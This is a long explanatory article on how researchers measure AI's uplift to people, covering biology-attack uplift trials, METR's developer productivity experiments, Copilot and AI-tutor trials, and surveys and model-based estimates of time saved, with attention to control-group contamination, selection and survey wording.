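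Ten participants with no scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with AI or without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The paper describes AI users as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although much of the evidence comes from the same ten people.

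The novices with AI also outscored experts working without it on three of the four sets of problems with expert scores. On one set about virology, the novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for the experts and 5% for the control group. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so it would be rash to conclude that a chatbot makes a novice as capable as a virologist.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem on which the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Everyone working on it had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore had to understand the right source but not search for it. They also report that they accidentally left out part of the instructions and that some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others. If their explanation is right, much of AI's advantage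 in the study came from finding information that the control group could have used just as well if they had found it.

### Why the bench and the screen disagree

That would help to explain the laboratory result, because the novices there had 156 hours to find information. People without AI may not find an answer in an afternoon, but over eight weeks they can read, watch videos and try again. The AI group's faster start fits this explanation. An internet-only baseline therefore depends heavily on how much time the control group has, and a patient attacker may have more time than any trial allows.

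Laboratory work also takes skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The control group in Hong and colleagues' trial had full access to YouTube, which both groups named as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Novices can't always tell when a model is wrong. The models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. A wrong answer in a computer-based test affects only one question, but in a laboratory it can waste several days and ruin all the work that depended on it.

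Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory saw a simple version of this while preparing a small pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). An early setup used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and volunteers kept getting instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to the text-based model o1, which seemed to solve the problem, although users complained about having to sift through its long answers.

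In the pilot, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and tests confirmed the protein for three and two respectively. If AI made no difference, a gap of four to three or larger in its favour would still occur about half the time. Staff helped anyone who got stuck in either group, so the pilot was partly a comparison of AI with the internet when both groups had an expert on hand.

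Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much, since most of the control group completed it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Hong and colleagues' workflow nearly met that condition, but almost nobody completed it with AI either. Researchers can't know in advance that a task falls between these extremes, which is a good reason to run larger pilots.

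Some of the gap may come from people using AI badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who had access to the same models. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Practice might close this gap, but there is little evidence that it would. People who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

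### Keeping AI away from the control group

Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI-written answers in ordinary search results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including AI answers in search results, on the participants' laptops and on the network. Neither method removes web pages written with a chatbot. No filter can reliably recognise those pages, so an internet-only group in 2025 still got a little help from AI.

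Covert use is harder to measure. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI for help with the study, and seven gave no answer. If all eleven had used it and got its full benefit, the measured effect would be about 14% smaller than the true one, which is far too little to hide a large effect. Leaving out the four who admitted it did not change the conclusions. The survey relies on honest answers, and nobody could watch what participants did at home.

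Zhang and colleagues recorded every request on their own AI platform, but they could not see whether anyone used a chatbot elsewhere. They argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. The lack of a bonus also makes the trial less realistic. McCaslin and colleagues note that many threat scenarios involve highly motivated people and recommend bonuses to reproduce some of that motivation, but a bonus also gives the control group a reason to use AI secretly.

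Participants always know whether they have AI. During the laboratory trial, people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with it became less convinced that it was helping. There is little sign that this discouraged the control group, since the two groups reported similar effort and frustration.

The AI models also changed during the studies. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Everyone in the group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison is still valid, but it covers a changing set of models, most of them from the first half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

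### Students in place of attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists for trials, so they recruit people who resemble them in some respects. Undergraduates in Boston may be as inexperienced as an attacker, but not as willing to spend years on a project or take dangerous risks. Company employees are convenient to recruit, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that they may be more technically skilled than many of the people who cause concern. The tasks are also substitutes for what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and all the materials, so their trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain them.

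The same difficulty arises outside biology. One of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed was testing people who stood in for hackers, and worried that the computer systems they attacked might not be realistic. If they weren't, the practitioner said, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another warned that a trial has to pick one route to an attack, and that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule it out on others.

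People disagree about whether novices are the right group to study. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. Some past attackers were trained scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific degrees, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A regulator who waits for novices to succeed could miss an earlier danger from experts.

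The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology doctorates has about 1,500 people without one for each person who has one. If individuals in both groups were equally likely to want to cause a catastrophe, an expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same total risk. That may well be true of the hardest projects, since most novices have practically no chance at them. But the number of novices matters more as AI makes them more capable, so it makes sense to test both groups.

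Evidence on experts comes mostly from planning exercises. Anthropic's 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model describes a test in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully workable. Laboratory trials would be harder to run because experts are expensive to recruit and differ so much from one another that random groups would have to be large. Researchers could instead compare each expert's performance on two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and vary which comes first. This removes most of the effect of differences between people, but it only works if the tasks are equally hard and the first teaches the expert little about the second.

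### What practitioners would change

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had worked on 16 studies, seven of which examined how much AI could help an attacker. To limit contamination, they suggest restricted laptops, separate rooms or schedules for the two groups, and monitoring of what the control group does online. They also suggest an amnesty after the study, when people can admit to using AI without losing pay. Researchers can then check whether leaving those people out changes the result. Hong and colleagues used several of these measures, including restricted laptops and separate rooms.

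Models can change during a trial, so the interviewees want developers to keep a fixed version available until the trial ends, through a secure system if necessary. It would then be clear which model the result applies to, but that model could be out of date by the time anyone reads the result. One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR, counted four frontier models launched while it was running. He recommends a new trial about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests for models released in between. He acknowledges that this schedule does not suit releases that a company can't undo, such as open models. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but adding another AI model would cost little once the participants are there.

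Interviewees also recommend training participants to use AI beforehand and measuring how well they use it. McCaslin and colleagues add that both groups should get the training, because it might teach some biology or make people more motivated. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before randomly assigning them to groups. Another suggestion is to ask experts, before a trial starts, how closely the task resembles the real threat and what they would conclude from each possible result. This makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards by saying the task was unrealistic.

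Readers can't know about many of these choices unless researchers report them. One interviewee complained that companies' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. STREAM sets out 28 reporting requirements for benchmark tests of AI models, but its advice on trials with people is only preliminary. Under that advice, researchers should explain how they chose the task, how they recruited participants and what they counted as a novice. They should also state which effects the trial was large enough to detect, what they did to prevent contamination, and any notable cases of it. For the AI group, they should report the models, the safeguards, any extra tools and the training.

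Some of these details could help an attacker. For benchmark tests, McCaslin and colleagues propose that companies leave such details out of the public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Companies could do the same for trials with people. Readers of a planning trial like Anthropic's would then at least know that someone outside the company had checked what the control group was allowed to use.

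## What goes wrong when workers are randomly assigned to work without AI?

Programmers who use AI every day have to give up a tool they rely on when they are assigned to work without it. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down. By early 2026, so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR called the data from its second trial unreliable. Most volunteers in a biology trial lose little by joining the control group, because they had no plans to use AI for the task being tested, such as building a virus.

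Researchers can randomise AI at work in three ways. They can randomise each task, so that everyone does some tasks with AI and some without. They can assign people or teams to work with AI or without it. They can also randomise only the offer of access and let people decline it.

Randomising individual tasks requires the fewest people because each programmer works both with and without AI, so differences in their speed largely cancel out. This matters in software because output varies a great deal. In a Microsoft trial described below, developers in the control group had been completing an average of 0.86 pieces of work a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. Two random groups of eight such developers would often differ by more than half of that average in a given week, even if nobody used AI. The drawback of randomising tasks is that every participant has to do about half of them without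 AI.

### METR's trial of early 2025

In METR's early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues randomised tasks and found that developers took 19% longer on those where they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%. Before each task was randomised, developers had forecast how long it would take without AI, and these forecasts were slightly longer for the tasks in the AI group. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to 19%.

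Developers mostly followed the rules. Staff found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings, and developers used AI in about 84% of the recorded tasks that allowed it. METR paid them $150 an hour, which presumably made them more willing to work without AI.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew better. The trial provides little evidence about today's coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task on their own.

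### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were adopting these agents. In February 2026, it reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial: 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial: 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

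Both intervals from the second trial include zero. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, so the 37-point difference between the two figures compares different groups and does not establish that the effect of AI changed by that much in less than a year. The new recruits also worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. METR believes, largely from talking to participants, that AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it considers its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

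### Missing people and missing tasks

A growing share of developers told METR that they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks of their own choosing. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

If some people refuse to take part before the coin flip, the comparison among those who remain is still valid, because chance still decides which of the remaining tasks get AI. But the result then applies only to people willing to work without AI. If the people who refuse are those who gain most, METR's figures understate the average gain among all developers. METR thinks this is likely, but it is not certain. Developers in the first trial believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and some said that using it took less effort. Someone may refuse to give up AI because working without it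 is tedious, even if it is no slower.

Developers who took part could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 80% on the other 40, so her average saving is (60 × 10% + 40 × 80%) ÷ 100 = 38%. If she withholds 20 of the 40 tasks that gain most from the study, METR can randomise only the remaining 80, and their average saving is (60 × 10% + 20 × 80%) ÷ 80 = 27.5%. If she withholds all 40, METR will measure a saving of 10%.

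A larger trial would narrow the interval around 27.5% but would not remove the bias from tasks that developers withheld. Checking that the two groups are alike would not reveal this bias, because the remaining tasks are still randomly assigned. METR discovered the problem by surveying developers. The survey gives the share of developers who withheld tasks, but a correction would require the number of missing tasks and the time AI would have saved on each.

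Some of the missing tasks also have an unclear counterfactual. Without AI, the developer might never do the 20-hour job. AI would then not have saved her 18 hours, since she spent two hours on a job she did not think was worth 20. Some participants told METR that they attempt different kinds of tasks now that they have agents, and METR warns that differences in time may not represent differences in value.

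METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who can earn more elsewhere lose money on every extra hour that a task takes without AI, so the lower rate gave them another reason not to take part or to hold back slow tasks. Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes most of the increase in selection to higher expectations of AI. But the pay cut coincided with the arrival of better tools, and nobody ran the second trial at the old rate, so the rise in refusals is weak evidence of how much more useful AI had become.

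The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the published data to estimate roughly how much selection might matter. The overall time saving was 6%. It was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest, so their expectations may have partly predicted the real gains. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then arrived at a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those observed.

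TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger contrast, and deliberately picked values that favoured large savings. But savings can still exceed 20%. A job that AI shortens from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, and METR's data cannot show how common such jobs are if developers don't submit them.

### Problems after the coin flip

Refusals and withheld tasks limit how far a trial's results apply to other developers and other work. Unfinished tasks make the comparison itself less reliable, because developers abandon them after learning whether they can use AI. Some of METR's participants were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

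Three tasks might take 2, 2 and 20 hours by hand, but 2 hours each with AI. AI would then cut the average from 8 hours to 2, a saving of 75%. But if developers abandon the long task whenever they have to do it by hand, the average without AI also falls to 2 hours, and AI appears to save nothing. METR adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, but this solves the problem only if AI saves about the same proportion of time on abandoned tasks as on the others.

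Counting the completed tasks in each group is a simple check. In the first trial, developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. If each task were equally likely to fall in either group, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine, so the gap alone is not a cause for alarm. METR also randomised 25 of the early tasks differently. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had not accidentally dropped any tasks.

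Agents make time harder to measure. Suppose a developer gives task A to an agent, works on task B for 50 minutes while she waits, and then spends 10 minutes checking A. Task A took an hour by the clock but about 10 minutes of her attention. If she reports the hour, the estimate leaves out the time AI freed for B. If B is one of her no-AI tasks, switching between the two may also slow B down and make AI look better than it is. Some developers told METR they struggled to report their time for this reason. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the hours might not be comparable even if reported accurately.

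### Randomising the offer instead

Workers have no reason to withhold tasks if researchers randomise only the offer of AI and count everything the workers produce. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses such trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers. In 2022 and 2023, the companies randomised access to Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code as a programmer typed. The manufacturer gave everyone access within weeks and randomised only the date. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, or packages of code submitted for review.

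At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. Over the first 29 weeks, the offer increased pull requests by an average of 3.91% across everyone who received it, including the many who were not using Copilot. As at Alibaba, dividing the effect of the offer by the extra take-up it caused gives the effect of using the tool.

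| Pull requests | Microsoft | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the offer | 3.91% | 9.41% |
| Extra take-up, averaged over the trial | 17.6% | 50.5% |
| Effect of use | 22.2% | 18.6% |

The take-up figures in the table can be calculated from the two effects that Cui and colleagues report. Microsoft's average take-up is far below the 44.2% who had adopted Copilot by the end of the 29 weeks, because many adopters signed up late. An analyst who divided by 44.2% instead would get 8.8%, less than half the correct answer.

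Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. At Microsoft, the interval is roughly −4% to 11% for the effect of being offered Copilot, and roughly −21% to 65% for the effect of using it. To reduce the uncertainty, Cui and colleagues used data from a longer period, gave more weight to weeks when the two groups differed most in take-up, and combined the companies. They estimate that using Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 26%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate, a 39% fall, was very imprecise, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

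If developers worked the same hours, 26% more pull requests would mean about 21% less time on each. In METR's first trial, tasks took 19% more time, but the people and tools were different. METR's developers had years of experience with their projects, and Copilot appeared to help newer Microsoft employees more than longer-serving ones (39% against 13%), though that gap could be due to chance. The trials also measured different outcomes. Developers can raise a count of pull requests by splitting one task into two, which METR's design prevents. However, that design also leaves out jobs that people would never have attempted without AI, which a count of pull requests includes.

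Workers randomly assigned to the control group may still want AI. Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers without Copilot had heard about such tools and wanted access. The design would be weaker still if nearly everyone already used AI. Suppose 95% of a control group uses some AI tool, and the offer of a new one raises the share to 98%. To estimate the effect of using AI, researchers would have to divide the effect of the offer by 0.03, which multiplies any error by about 33. The estimate would also apply only to the 3% who started using AI because of the offer, who are unlikely to be typical.

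### When the control group lacks a whole programme

A control group may miss out on other things besides the AI. At Accenture, developers who received access to Copilot could also attend a training session, and their managers encouraged them to use Copilot. In trials of AI tutors, the treatment group often receives much more than this in addition to the AI.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes in each school and grade were to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Test scores in these classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the control classes (interval 0.027 to 0.488).

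All the teachers had the same training before the draw, so the training can't explain the gain. But the Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, and their students worked in pairs. Their teachers followed a four-step lesson plan that ended with a class discussion and a summary, and on-site staff prepared the devices and fixed technical problems. The control classes continued with standard lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the pair work or the lesson plan. Google says the programme is "not a technological fix" and calls the teachers' contributions just as essential as the AI.

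Google also reports a gain of 0.380 for students who completed 12 hours. This is roughly the effect of assignment divided by 0.69, the share of students who reached 12 hours. That calculation assumes students with fewer hours gained nothing. If every hour helps equally, Google's estimate of 0.016 per hour implies a gain of only about 0.19 for 12 hours.

In the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, the control group had substitutes for much of the programme. Oreopoulos and Low report that 14 of the 18 schools used other practice software, without conversational AI, in at least some control sessions. Students in the programme averaged about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, doing exercises matched to their test scores. They gained about 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. Other researchers had estimated the hourly gain from Khan Academy without the tutor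 at 0.0047 on average, and 0.0086 in classrooms where practice was most productive.

The gain in Sierra Leone was more than three times the yearly gain in Tennessee, but this doesn't show that Gemini is the better tutor. The Gemini programme replaced ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers, while the Khan Academy programme replaced remedial sessions that often already used software.

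To isolate the tutor's effect, researchers could give a third group the same programme with the tutor switched off. Suppose students with Khan Academy alone gained 0.06 standard deviations more than students in the usual sessions, and students who also had Khanmigo gained 0.08 more. The tutor would then account for 0.02. Detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 16 times as many students as detecting one of 0.08, so this trial would be expensive. A school would need it to decide whether to pay extra for the tutor, but not to choose between its current lessons and the whole programme.

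### Redesigning the trials

METR has proposed six ways to continue its research on developers. Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, would address refusals and withheld tasks most directly. Someone who won't give up AI for months might agree to for a week. If 800 tasks took two hours each, increasing the rate from $50 to $150 an hour would raise total pay from $80,000 to $240,000, still far below the $1.9 million cost of the eight-week biology trial. But a short trial leaves out long projects, where agents may save the most time.

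Researchers could also assign fewer tasks to the no-AI group, an option that METR does not list. If one task in five had to be done without AI, instead of one in two, a trial would need about 56% more tasks for the same precision. But developers would have to work without AI much less often, so they might withhold fewer tasks.

METR could also give every developer the same tasks. Developers could then no longer withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, but they wouldn't be working on projects they know. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Copilot users built a basic web server 56% faster. They object that most software work is unlike such a task, and that the AI's training data probably included many similar programs.

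Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks. But METR expects that more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would lose the precision that comes from comparing each developer's work with and without AI.

METR's remaining proposals are to test agents working alone, study records of real work and use questionnaires, none of which requires anyone to give up AI. Tests of agents show what the AI can do, but not how long a developer would have taken without it. Records cover far more work than any trial, but METR (2026) cautions, in a May report on a survey of AI use, that they typically suffer from selection effects. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a roll-out at Microsoft, cites earlier estimates from such records that range from no effect to a 40% increase in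 merged pull requests. Questionnaires are easy to run, but *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that positive effects were more common in developers' perceptions than in objective measurements.

The most informative next trial would probably pay developers well, assign only a small share of their work to be done without AI, and have them list all their planned work before any of it is randomly assigned. Some people would still refuse to take part, but researchers could report how much the refusals might change the result. Suppose 90% of the invited developers take part and AI saves them 30% of their time on average, while those who refuse would have saved between 0% and 90%. The average saving across everyone invited is then between 27% and 36%. If half refuse, the range widens to between 15% and 60%.

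## Can people say how they would have done without AI?

METR's early-2025 trial is the only known study that both measured AI's effect on a group of workers and collected the same workers' estimates of that effect. The 16 developers believed that AI had cut their task times by about 20%, but it had increased them by 19%. METR puts the average error at 40 percentage points.

Surveys of AI's effects are less trustworthy if people using later tools make the same mistake. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the error came partly from inexperience with AI, which would not apply to people who use it all day. Anthropic (2025) adds that AI did badly in the trial on the kind of work Anthropic's staff keep for themselves, such as tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of a large project.

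Regular AI users have increasingly little recent experience of working without it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who had not personally written any code for about five months. Someone in that position has to guess how long a task would take by hand today.

Even if the error were the same size today, we don't know how to correct for it. In the trial, tasks took about 1.5 times as long as developers believed (1.19 ÷ 0.8). Suppose someone now says AI makes them three times as fast, so a task takes 33% of the time it would take by hand. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 50%, or twice as fast. Adding the 39-point difference instead gives 72%, or 1.4 times as fast. One trial with 16 people isn't enough to determine which correction is better, or whether either is right.

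Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments. But METR points out that most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, so better tools may explain part of the gap.

### Time saved and value gained

People also change what they work on once they have AI, so the question "how much faster are you?" is ambiguous. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour by hand. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, and she keeps spending four hours on each kind of work.

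| Day's work | Documents | Pull requests | Hours by hand | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| After AI | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

Her gain is 33% on her old mix of tasks (8 ÷ 6 = 1.33) and 50% on her new mix (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5). Her value uplift, the increase in the total value of her work, can differ from both because it depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth to her. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

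The gap between the three figures widens as AI's advantage grows. If a pull request took five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the gain would be 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. The old-task figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The new-task figure is too high because it counts all the new work as work she would have done by hand, when she would have skipped much of it. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it faster.

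*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this ordering, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. The ordering can fail if people misjudge how much AI helps with each task, as the developers in METR's study did on average. Someone who spends hours on work that AI has made pleasant but no faster could even lose value.

### What 349 workers reported

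METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked about value in three ways: how long respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI.

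The median answers about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer about speed was higher, at 3 times, as METR had expected because of Cadillac tasks. But the answers about value also disagreed with each other. Someone who needs twice as long without AI should produce about half as much value in the same time, yet METR found a meaningful gap between answers to the first and third questions. Different wordings of nearly the same question can therefore change the result, regardless of whether people's beliefs are true.

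Survey respondents, asked in the same words about three dates, put their value uplift from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The first date falls within METR's trial, which found that AI slowed developers down. The two results don't contradict each other, because the trial measured time rather than value and studied different people, who were working on projects they knew unusually well. But March 2025 is the only one of the three dates with a measurement to compare with the survey, and that measurement doesn't support the respondents' estimate.

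About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen AI users may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more accurate or simply more cautious, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both were overstating their gains. This checks only the most extreme answers, and a median would hardly change if all seven were wrong.

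Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep access for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, because it had a language model estimate the salaries and some respondents offered more than they earned. Most of the value of any extra output goes to the employer, so what an employee would pay is a poor measure of it. METR suggests giving the answers real consequences in future by taking away some respondents' access for a month. It also recommends asking managers, who might judge the value of an employee's work with less bias.

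### Anthropic asks its staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Anthropic's model Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. They estimated that the gain had been 20% a year earlier. The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product or misremembered the previous year.

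The answer options may have mattered too. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered one option for getting less done, one for no significant change, and six for getting more done. If Claude slowed one person by 5% and another by half, both would have ticked the same box. The wording compared output with "before", which could mean before Claude, before the latest model or before the person had learned the job.

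Staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Examples included documentation, tests and interactive dashboards. If Claude assisted with 59% of their work, this is about 16% of all their work.

A March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff asked only about the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless, to exclude extra work they took on because of AI. The median respondent estimated producing four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. At around the same time, METR's respondents gave estimates at most half as large, but for value rather than output. Most of them did not work at Anthropic and would not have had this model, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's staff exaggerate more than other people.

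Staff surveys can also understate what AI can do. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

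METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that this answer covers everything from 0% to 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen this answer, yet few readers would call a 40% chance very low. Staff also read in the survey's title and opening that the company would use the results to rule a safety threshold in or out, and the key table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

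Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact people whose answers implied low risk, although they could have misread the question too. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic stated in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one.

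METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research during months of public use. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and letting people enter any percentage. These changes would make the staff's opinions clearer, though METR also doubted that people can judge the limits of a model they have barely used.

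### Asking a model instead

A language model can read a record of finished work and estimate how long a person would have needed without AI. METR tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, produced by seven of its technical staff. One model summarised the transcripts, and a second, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful parts. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another.

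The time actually spent is also partly a guess. METR split each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message to the agent. Half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing therefore counts as no time, which inflates the estimated saving. A single short message counts as ten minutes, which reduces the estimate. The person with the largest saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged no more than about 1.5. Running several agents may produce more work per hour, but some of that work may hardly matter.

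METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 made by its staff, 26 of them about their own transcripts. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and most were longer. However, the staff were also guessing how long the work would have taken without AI, a judgement that METR's trial found to be unreliable, so agreement with them doesn't show that the model's estimates are accurate. If the staff also overestimate the time they save, the model's estimates are further from the truth than this check suggests.

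The trial could provide a better test, because its developers recorded how long they spent on the tasks they completed without AI. A model could estimate those times from the finished code, and its estimates could be compared with the recorded hours. METR suggests validating the method against a randomised trial. Even if the model passed, Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI, would remain a problem. One staff member judged that about 3.5 of 8 pull requests would not have existed without AI, and these made up 47% of the estimated time for that work.

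METR's transcripts also leave out the work people did without the agent. If a researcher codes with Claude Code for four hours at four times her usual speed and spends another four hours in meetings, she does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, which makes her 2.5 times as productive over the day rather than four times. For these reasons, METR regards the time savings as a soft upper bound on productivity gains.

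Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three models estimated how long each pull request would have taken without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated unaided work, compared with 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on only two days out of 101, but the share was similarly low, about 1%, in the second half of 2025, when there were many more days to count.

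Nobody can do over 24 hours of work by hand in a day, but a day with that much estimated work is weaker evidence of help from AI than it seems, because Epoch had to infer from the code's timestamps when people worked. An engineer who spends three days on a change and saves it to the project's history once will appear to have done all of it on the last day. The models' estimates also differed. For the typical pull request, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest, so one model might estimate 12 hours for a day that another puts at 30. The models agreed closely on which pull requests were bigger, which makes the upward trend more believable than the number of hours.

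Anthropic researchers extended this kind of estimate to the whole economy in 2025. From chat transcripts, they estimated that Claude cut the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speedup, and that people regularly used it for tasks making up 11% of work by wages. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR objects that the fivefold figure comes from the requests people chose to give Claude. The calculation applies that figure to all the work in a category, but a translator who gets one paragraph done five times as fast may not gain as much on the rest of her translating.

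### Eight times as much code

With records of output, nobody has to imagine working without AI, but the output still has to be converted into value. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what the figure implied about research.

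He used a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of its inputs. In the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard choice in economics, research output is

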